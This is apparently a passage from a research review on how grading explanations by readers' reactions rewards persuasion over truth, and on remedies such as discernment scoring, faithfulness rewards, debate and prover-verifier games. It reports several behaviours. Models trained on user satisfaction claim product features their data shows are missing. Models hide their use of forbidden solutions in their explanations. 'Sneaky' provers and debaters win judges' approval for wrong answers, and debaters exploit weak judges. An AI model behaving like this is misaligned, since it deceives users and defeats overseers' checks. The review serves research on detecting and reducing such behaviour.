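Users often rate an answer before they can find out whether it was true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models trained for immediate user satisfaction in a simulated shop. Customers saw only the prices, while the assistant had a table of each product's features, sometimes with gaps. A customer might ask for a cheap 8K television and rate the conversation before owning the television.

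The researchers wrote three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one version, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another, it showed that the feature was missing, and in the third it left the matter open. A separate language model classified what the assistant told the customer. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| The assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
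|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Missing | 11.8% | 67.9% |

This change makes the assistant much less useful to a customer. Suppose half of the products have the feature and the assistant's table is complete. A claim that the feature was present would be true 88% of the time before training and 59% after, only slightly better than the 50% chance the customer could assume by ignoring the assistant.

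Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions, and found that its claims no longer matched these beliefs, so it hadn't simply become confused. Training had changed what it told customers much more than what it could report about the product. This resembles the vault, where the information is in the system but training doesn't reward the system for passing it on. The shop is an extreme case, though, because customers could check only the price, whereas an ordinary buyer could return the television and leave a bad review.

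### A judge who can check the answer but not the reasons

In both the shop and the reading task, the judge lacked the facts to tell whether an answer was right. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied reward models that could often identify a right answer but had no access to the process that produced it. The explanations were chains of thought, the steps a language model writes out before its answer.

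They used two tasks. In Math Book, a model solved an algebra problem with access to a set of worked solutions, including the one for that problem, but was instructed not to use them. In BiasQA, the model chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence that mentioned someone's occupation, such as toolmaker, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes.

To test whether the model had used the forbidden information, the researchers swapped the solution for one to an unrelated problem, or replaced the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". Llama 3.1 8B, the main model they tested, was 18.1 points more accurate at algebra with the solution than without it, but the share of its explanations that mentioned using the solution differed by only 1.6 points. The model was therefore already using the solution without disclosing it before any further training.

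The reward models favored responses that hid their use of the solution. In a sample of algebra responses, the larger model scored right answers higher than wrong ones, but lowered the score of a right answer if the explanation mentioned using the solution. The highest-scoring response was therefore one that copied the answer and presented the working as original.

Ferreira and colleagues first used a reward model only to select responses. The language model wrote 16, and they kept the one with the highest score. Compared with taking a single response, this raised accuracy in Math Book from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Some of the gain didn't depend on access to the solution, since the selected answers also became more accurate when it wasn't available. The gap between the two conditions narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points. In BiasQA, the corresponding gap widened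 from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while admissions rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

The researchers also trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring of ten responses over the lowest-scoring one. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the right or stereotyped answer only when the forbidden information was present, and the explanation didn't mention that information. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations when they took the majority verdict of 16 responses. The last two rows show the results of their proposed fix.

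| Training | Math Book, 8B reward model | Math Book, 27B reward model | BiasQA, 8B reward model | BiasQA, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 27.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 34.0% | 33.9% | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Warning if the answer changed | 33.6% | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| Warning if the answer changed and had matched the forbidden cue | 31.6% | 32.5% | 3.9% | 11.7% |

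Ordinary training made explanations less faithful in three of the four columns and more faithful in the other. When the model gave only its most likely response, the changes in Math Book were small (from 24.8% to 25.7% and 27.2%), and results on BiasQA again got clearly worse only with the larger reward model. Preference training can therefore make explanations less faithful, but how much depends on which responses the reward model scores highly.

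### Telling the judge what the answer depended on

The repair gives the reward model evidence it would otherwise lack. For each response, the program has the model that wrote it answer a version of the question without the forbidden information. If the answer changes, the program adds a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the original response before the reward model scores it. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer was right or stereotyped and the new one isn't. This wrongly flags fewer responses, but the developer has to know which answer the forbidden information points to.

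With the larger reward model, the repair more than halved the share of unfaithful explanations in BiasQA. It did little in Math Book, where three of the four repaired results were slightly better than ordinary training and one was slightly worse. Perhaps the reward model scored right answers so highly that using the solution still earned more reward, even with the warning attached. In BiasQA, a model could give up the stereotyped answer without giving up a right one.

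The program adds the warning whether or not the explanation admits using the forbidden information. Hiding that use no longer helps the model, but admitting it brings no extra reward, and the surest way to avoid the warning is not to use the information at all. Some of the improvement in BiasQA came from models using the information less, as access to the occupation made less difference to the repaired models' answers. Admissions also became more common in most cases. Cheah and colleagues, by contrast, directly reward a model for admitting that an inserted phrase changed its answer.

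Both methods require someone to suspect the feature that the model is wrongly using. Ferreira and colleagues knew what the model shouldn't use and could easily remove it. A hospital could edit a skin fold out of an X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changed, but only if someone had thought to suspect skin folds. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having language models look for a set list of sensitive features and rewrite the input without them, which would save work, but people would still have to choose the list. They also tested the repair in only two artificial settings, with reward models in place of human judges.

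### Testing the judge

A developer who plans to train on human verdicts can first use a modest number of cases with known answers to estimate how often the judge approves right answers and how often she approves wrong ones. If she approves right ones far more often, training on her verdicts may work much like training on correct answers. Chandna and colleagues' repaired run is an encouraging example. The reward model had learned from general preferences, not from an answer key, but accuracy still rose by 23 points once the reward model was given the story.

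A developer has to measure judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones more than once, because training the model can reduce it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had some ability to spot the untrained model's wrong answers and almost none to spot the trained model's. If a developer keeps collecting verdicts from such people during training, the extra reward for a correct answer shrinks as the model's arguments become more convincing. The developer would have to repeat the test on the model's latest answers and stop relying on the verdicts when the judges' ability became too weak.

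The judge also needs a separate test for faithfulness. A radiologist may be excellent at recognising skin folds without knowing whether the solver relied on one. More time with the X-ray would help her judge the diagnosis, but to judge the explanation she needs to see what the solver reports when the fold is removed from the image.

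## Ways of grading that separate informing from persuading

The argument against training explainers on readers' reactions has four premises: some features of explanations make readers more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong; this greater acceptance raises the grade; explainers easily learn these features in training; and nothing in the grade penalises them. The argument fails if a developer can make any one of these premises false. Some proposals change how the developer scores readers' decisions. Others test the model instead of the reader, or give the explainer an opponent.

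### Counting right and wrong advice equally

When the solver is usually right, an accuracy grade rewards explanations that push readers to accept its advice whether or not it is correct. A developer can remove this advantage by rewarding discernment (h − f) instead, which gives equal weight to the acceptance rates for right advice (h) and wrong advice (f). A push that raises both rates by d then leaves the grade unchanged, since (h + d) − (f + d) = h − f. The second premise therefore no longer holds. The table uses the same readers as before and a solver that is right in 90% of cases.

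| | h | f | Accuracy | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Blind push | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Better discernment | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Full deference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Constant warnings | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In training, the developer can get the same effect by giving each case with wrong advice p/(1 − p) times the weight of a case with right advice, which is nine times here. In the earlier example, a confident tone won nine comparisons and lost one. The loss now counts as much as the nine wins together, so a confident tone has no net advantage. The developer has to apply the weight after the program has adjusted the scores within each group. Multiplying the raw rewards by nine would have no effect, because the program would then divide them by a standard deviation nine times as large.

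Equal weighting also changes what the explainer learns about the solver's mistakes. Accuracy training taught the explainer to ignore the blurred patch, which appeared in 60% of the scans the solver got wrong and 10% of those it got right. Under a discernment grade, arguing for every diagnosis scores 0, while arguing against the diagnoses with a patch scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. An explainer that uses the patch slightly lowers readers' accuracy at the first hospital but raises it much more at the second, where most of the solver's advice is wrong.

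As with an accuracy grade, the developer needs every case labeled with its correct answer, but mistaken labels matter more here. Of 1,000 cases at p = 0.9, only 100 contain wrong advice. If 2% of the labels are mistaken, the developer will count 116 cases as errors, although the advice was right in 18 of them. The developer could get more errors by asking a language model to defend wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did, but these might not resemble the errors the solver makes by itself.

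The last row of the table shows another problem. An explainer that constantly warns readers can score higher on discernment than any other policy listed and still leave them less accurate than when they started, because they reject too much good advice from a good solver. Telling readers how often the solver is right might partly fix this.

A blind push can also raise discernment when it changes the two acceptance rates by different amounts. Suppose it persuades a fifth of the people who would otherwise have refused. If the acceptance rate is 0.80 for right answers (h) and 0.50 for wrong ones (f), discernment falls from 0.30 to 0.24. But when Kim and colleagues' participants saw only the answers, they accepted wrong ones more often than right ones. The same push would raise their discernment from −11.0 to −8.8 points without giving them any information. A developer should therefore avoid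 training on questions where readers start out preferring the wrong answer.

Like an accuracy grade, a discernment grade pays as much for an invented reason for doubt as for the real one.

### Testing readers after the explanation is gone

Suppose a radiologist reads diagnoses with explanations for 50 scans, and a week later judges 50 new scans without explanations. If the developer grades the explanations solely by how well she judges the new scans, a confident tone in the first week raises the grade only if it taught her something. This again undermines the second premise, because whether she accepted the explained advice no longer affects the grade. Giving away the answers to the first 50 scans doesn't raise the grade either.

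Pruthi and colleagues' *Evaluating Explanations* introduced this kind of test for language models. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples of the teacher's answers, with or without the teacher's explanations. The student then predicts the teacher's answers to new questions without seeing any explanations. The test grades the explanations by how much they raise the student's score.

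In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé (2025) used the test on models that identify fake hotel and product reviews. Each student saw only 10 or 20 examples, because a student with many examples learns well enough from the answers alone. The researchers tried three teachers on both kinds of review. Ordinary explanations raised the students' scores in five of the six settings, by 0.6 to 10.7 points out of 100, and lowered them by 1.3 points in the sixth.

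The small samples suggest a practical problem for training. A student needs several examples to learn anything, so its score belongs to the whole set rather than to any one explanation. Shu and colleagues' program compares eight explanations of the same text, and it would be hard to tell from a delayed test which of the eight was responsible for the result. A developer could train a separate student for each version of the explainer, but would get far fewer scores for the same effort.

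The test can also miss real help. A highlighted sentence in an encyclopedia lets a reader confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm, but it won't help her with the next question. If the later test still shows her the solver's advice, an explainer could also score well by giving her a lasting trust in everything the solver reports. To prevent this, the developer would have to withhold the advice or give equal weight to cases where it is right and cases where it is wrong.

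One experiment comes close to testing this on people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read two language models arguing opposite sides of a claim, then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone who believed that supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about American policy in the 1970s, then say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. People were right 50.6% of the time on the question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the different question after it. The second figure was not significantly above chance, and people answered right after the debate, so the result provides little evidence about lasting skill.

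### Rewarding faithfulness without a reader

A developer can grade explanations without involving readers. Cheah and colleagues reward a model for mentioning an insertion only when the insertion changed the answer, so a confident tone doesn't affect the grade.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, inserting either single random words or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". To stop a model from earning reward by always or never mentioning the insertion, they made sure the insertion changed the answer in half of the training cases. Either habit then earns the reward exactly half the time. Similarly, an explanation that pushes people toward an answer whether or not it is correct earns nothing under a discernment grade.

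The researchers measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on random words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 on opinions. If false mentions and omissions were equally common, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that about 83% of explanations were correct on this point. The paper also reports 0.664 and 0.607 for a different skill (saying yes or no when asked whether an opinion changed the answer), so one pair may be a copying error.

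Models trained only on those yes-or-no questions learned to detect an inserted word's influence but usually didn't disclose it. Their explanations often included generic remarks that the word had not affected the decision. Rewarding disclosure taught models both to detect the influence and to disclose it.

The skill carried over to new sets of questions but mostly not to new kinds of insertion. Llama reached 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, but training on opinions didn't help it with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

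Cheah and colleagues determined only once, before training, which insertions mattered, so the reward could become outdated as the model changed. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no insertion, which lowers the risk of a wrong mention but may leave out context a reader needs. The program detected mentions by matching word forms, so it would presumably credit a denial such as "my teacher's opinion didn't influence me".

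Zhao and Daumé reward consistency instead. They noticed that GPT-4 would cite a hotel review's "positive language" as evidence that the review was genuine and, when asked to defend the opposite verdict, as evidence that it was fake. A reason that supports both answers can't explain why the model chose one of them. Their score measures how much an explanation e raises the model's own odds for its answer a to question q, against the opposite answer:

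log [P(a given q and e) / P(not a given q and e)] − log [P(a given q) / P(not a given q)]

If a model gives its answer a 60% chance without the explanation and 90% with it, the score is the increase in log-odds, 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79, using natural logarithms. Between 62% and 86% of the explanations from the three models scored below zero, meaning the model gave its own answer a lower chance with the explanation than without it.

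The researchers generated 80 explanations for each review and trained the models to prefer the highest-scoring ones to the lowest. Average scores rose in all six settings but stayed below zero in three of them. In the student test described above, students taught with the trained models' explanations predicted the teacher's answers better than students taught with ordinary explanations, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. This is some independent evidence that the explanations became more informative.

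But this reward is close to an agreement grade in which the model reads its own explanation. A description of an imaginary pocket of air would score well if it made the solver more confident of a collapsed lung, even though the solver had based its diagnosis on a fold of skin. Consistency is at most a necessary condition for faithfulness, a limit acknowledged in the paper's title. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, and rewording the prompt noticeably changed the ranking of explanations.

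Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained a model with examples instead of a reward. They hid each word of an input in turn, found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer, and trained the model to name that word. In other versions, they trained it to blank the word out, or to replace it so that the answer would change. An explanation passed the test if making the change it described altered the model's answer.

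Doi and colleagues tried this with two sizes of the model Tulu 2 on three tasks, such as judging whether a post was positive or negative. The share of explanations that passed rose in 15 of 18 combinations and fell in the other three. When the larger model explained its judgment of a post by naming a word, the share rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. That is low, but even the training examples passed only 30.4% of the time, because removing a single word often isn't enough to change an answer. The improvement carried over to new tasks mainly when the model named words. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped people.

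Any test that changes one factor at a time can miss factors the solver relied on. Suppose a referral note mentions a fever and a cough, and either would be enough for the solver to diagnose pneumonia. Removing just one wouldn't change the diagnosis, so the test would penalise an explanation for mentioning either, even though the solver relied on both. Correlated features cause a similar problem. If a bank's solver uses postcodes as a substitute for race, it would give the same answer if the developer changed only the applicant's recorded race.

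A faithful explanation can also mislead. For instance, a patient may accept a wrong diagnosis because she can't tell that the line the explanation points to is a fold of skin. Rewarding faithfulness removes the incentive to persuade but doesn't change what persuades people, so the first premise may still be true. A faithful explanation may also contain too little information to help, as when the only reason given for calling a post negative is the word "hate".

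### Giving the explainer an opponent

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Each debater still earns its reward by persuading the judge, so the second premise remains true. Debate targets the fourth premise, because a debater's tricks count against it if the opponent can expose them. If one model described an imaginary pocket of air, the other could point out that the lung's blood vessels continue through that area.

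Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote from it, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, the researchers used a "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge asked questions.

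| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive. One model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another, which didn't know the right answer, chose the version most likely to persuade the judge. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, but fell as consultants did. Both trends come from experiments in which the judges were language models, not people.

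Khan and colleagues' formula for persuasiveness helps explain the difference. They give each debater a rating like a chess player's, and a debater with rating A beats one with rating B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). When two copies of one model debate, the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the model's rating when arguing for right answers and its rating when arguing for wrong ones. A gap of 100 points gives 64% accuracy, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. Smoother prose that added 50 points to both ratings would not change the judge's accuracy. In the experiment, more persuasive models had larger gaps, so their ratings rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

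A consultant argues without an opponent, so no opposing argument offsets its gains in persuasiveness. Consultants argued for right and wrong answers equally often, so the judge's accuracy was ½ + (h − f)/2, where h and f are the rates at which the judge accepted right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell because choosing persuasive arguments raised f more than h. If it had raised both equally, accuracy would not have changed. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones.

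A later study of people talking with one language model fits this account. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer. Arguing for a falsehood worked less well only when people were already confident of the truth. This was uncommon, since people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

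### When debate helps the judge

The result depends on evidence the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without the tool for checking quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent its own version of the story and the judge couldn't tell. Their debaters knew more than the judge only because they had the text. Other experiments that Carro and colleagues review suggest that this information gap matters. Without one, debate hasn't consistently done better than letting the judge answer alone, and in one 2026 study it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognising right answers.

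In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology, with no information gap and no quotations to check. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant increase. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance and so had more room to improve, which weakens the comparison. Judging from the percentages, the groups probably had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be random variation.

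*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate more helpful than consultancy for people with differing beliefs about COVID-19. People who judged debates were right 70.1% of the time, while language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

Language models weren't always good judges in Carro and colleagues' study, however. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. In training, a model would normally replace the human judge, so a debate that helps people could teach the debaters very little if that model can't follow it.

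Developers have begun to train on debates despite this problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge model decides. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

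A developer can also discard low-confidence verdicts. When Khan and colleagues kept only debate verdicts in which people were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy was 94%. In Carro and colleagues' harder setting, keeping only verdicts with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

Debate doesn't reward faithful explanations of a solver's reasoning. The two models argue about whether the lung has collapsed, and either can win without revealing what led the solver to its diagnosis.

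### Training against a checker

An opponent can also work by teaching the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. In each round:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds and known answers.
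2. The prover plays one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that do.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

This targets the first and third premises, at least for the verifier. The sneaky prover looks for features that make wrong solutions convincing, and the verifier learns to resist them, so such features become harder to find.

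The researchers also tested the verifiers with provers rewarded only for winning the verifier's approval. This amounts to an agreement grade with a model as the reader. Until the fourth round, provers trained against verifiers a thousandth of their size could still win approval with fewer than 20% of their answers correct. After the initial round, provers trained against verifiers a hundredth of their size did not learn to do this within the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed.

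People then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. Training a prover only to get right answers made its solutions long and hard to follow, and people judged them less accurately. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though that result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. Some of what the models learned about convincing a small verifier therefore seems to carry over to people, whether it helps or misleads them.

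The method requires problems with known answers, and the helpful prover got only about 60% of problems right, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for right answers. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and the solutions were hard for people to check when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues, like Fok, treat being easy to check as separate from reporting how the model reasoned, and they reward only ease of checking.

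Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the loss of accuracy by separating the solver from the explainer. They first train a solver to get right answers, and then a "translator" rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, while keeping the solver's answer. On school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained both to solve the problems and to convince the verifier. They call the translator faithful, meaning only that its final answer matches the solver's.

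The translator's reward resembles a discernment grade, but it still favors convincing the verifier when the solver is wrong. An explanation that convinces the verifier more than average earns points if the solver is right and loses points if the solver is wrong. An explanation that convinces it less than average loses two points whether the solver is right or wrong. With four explanations per solution, a convincing explanation of a wrong answer always loses less than two points. Kim and Lee didn't test the explanations on people.
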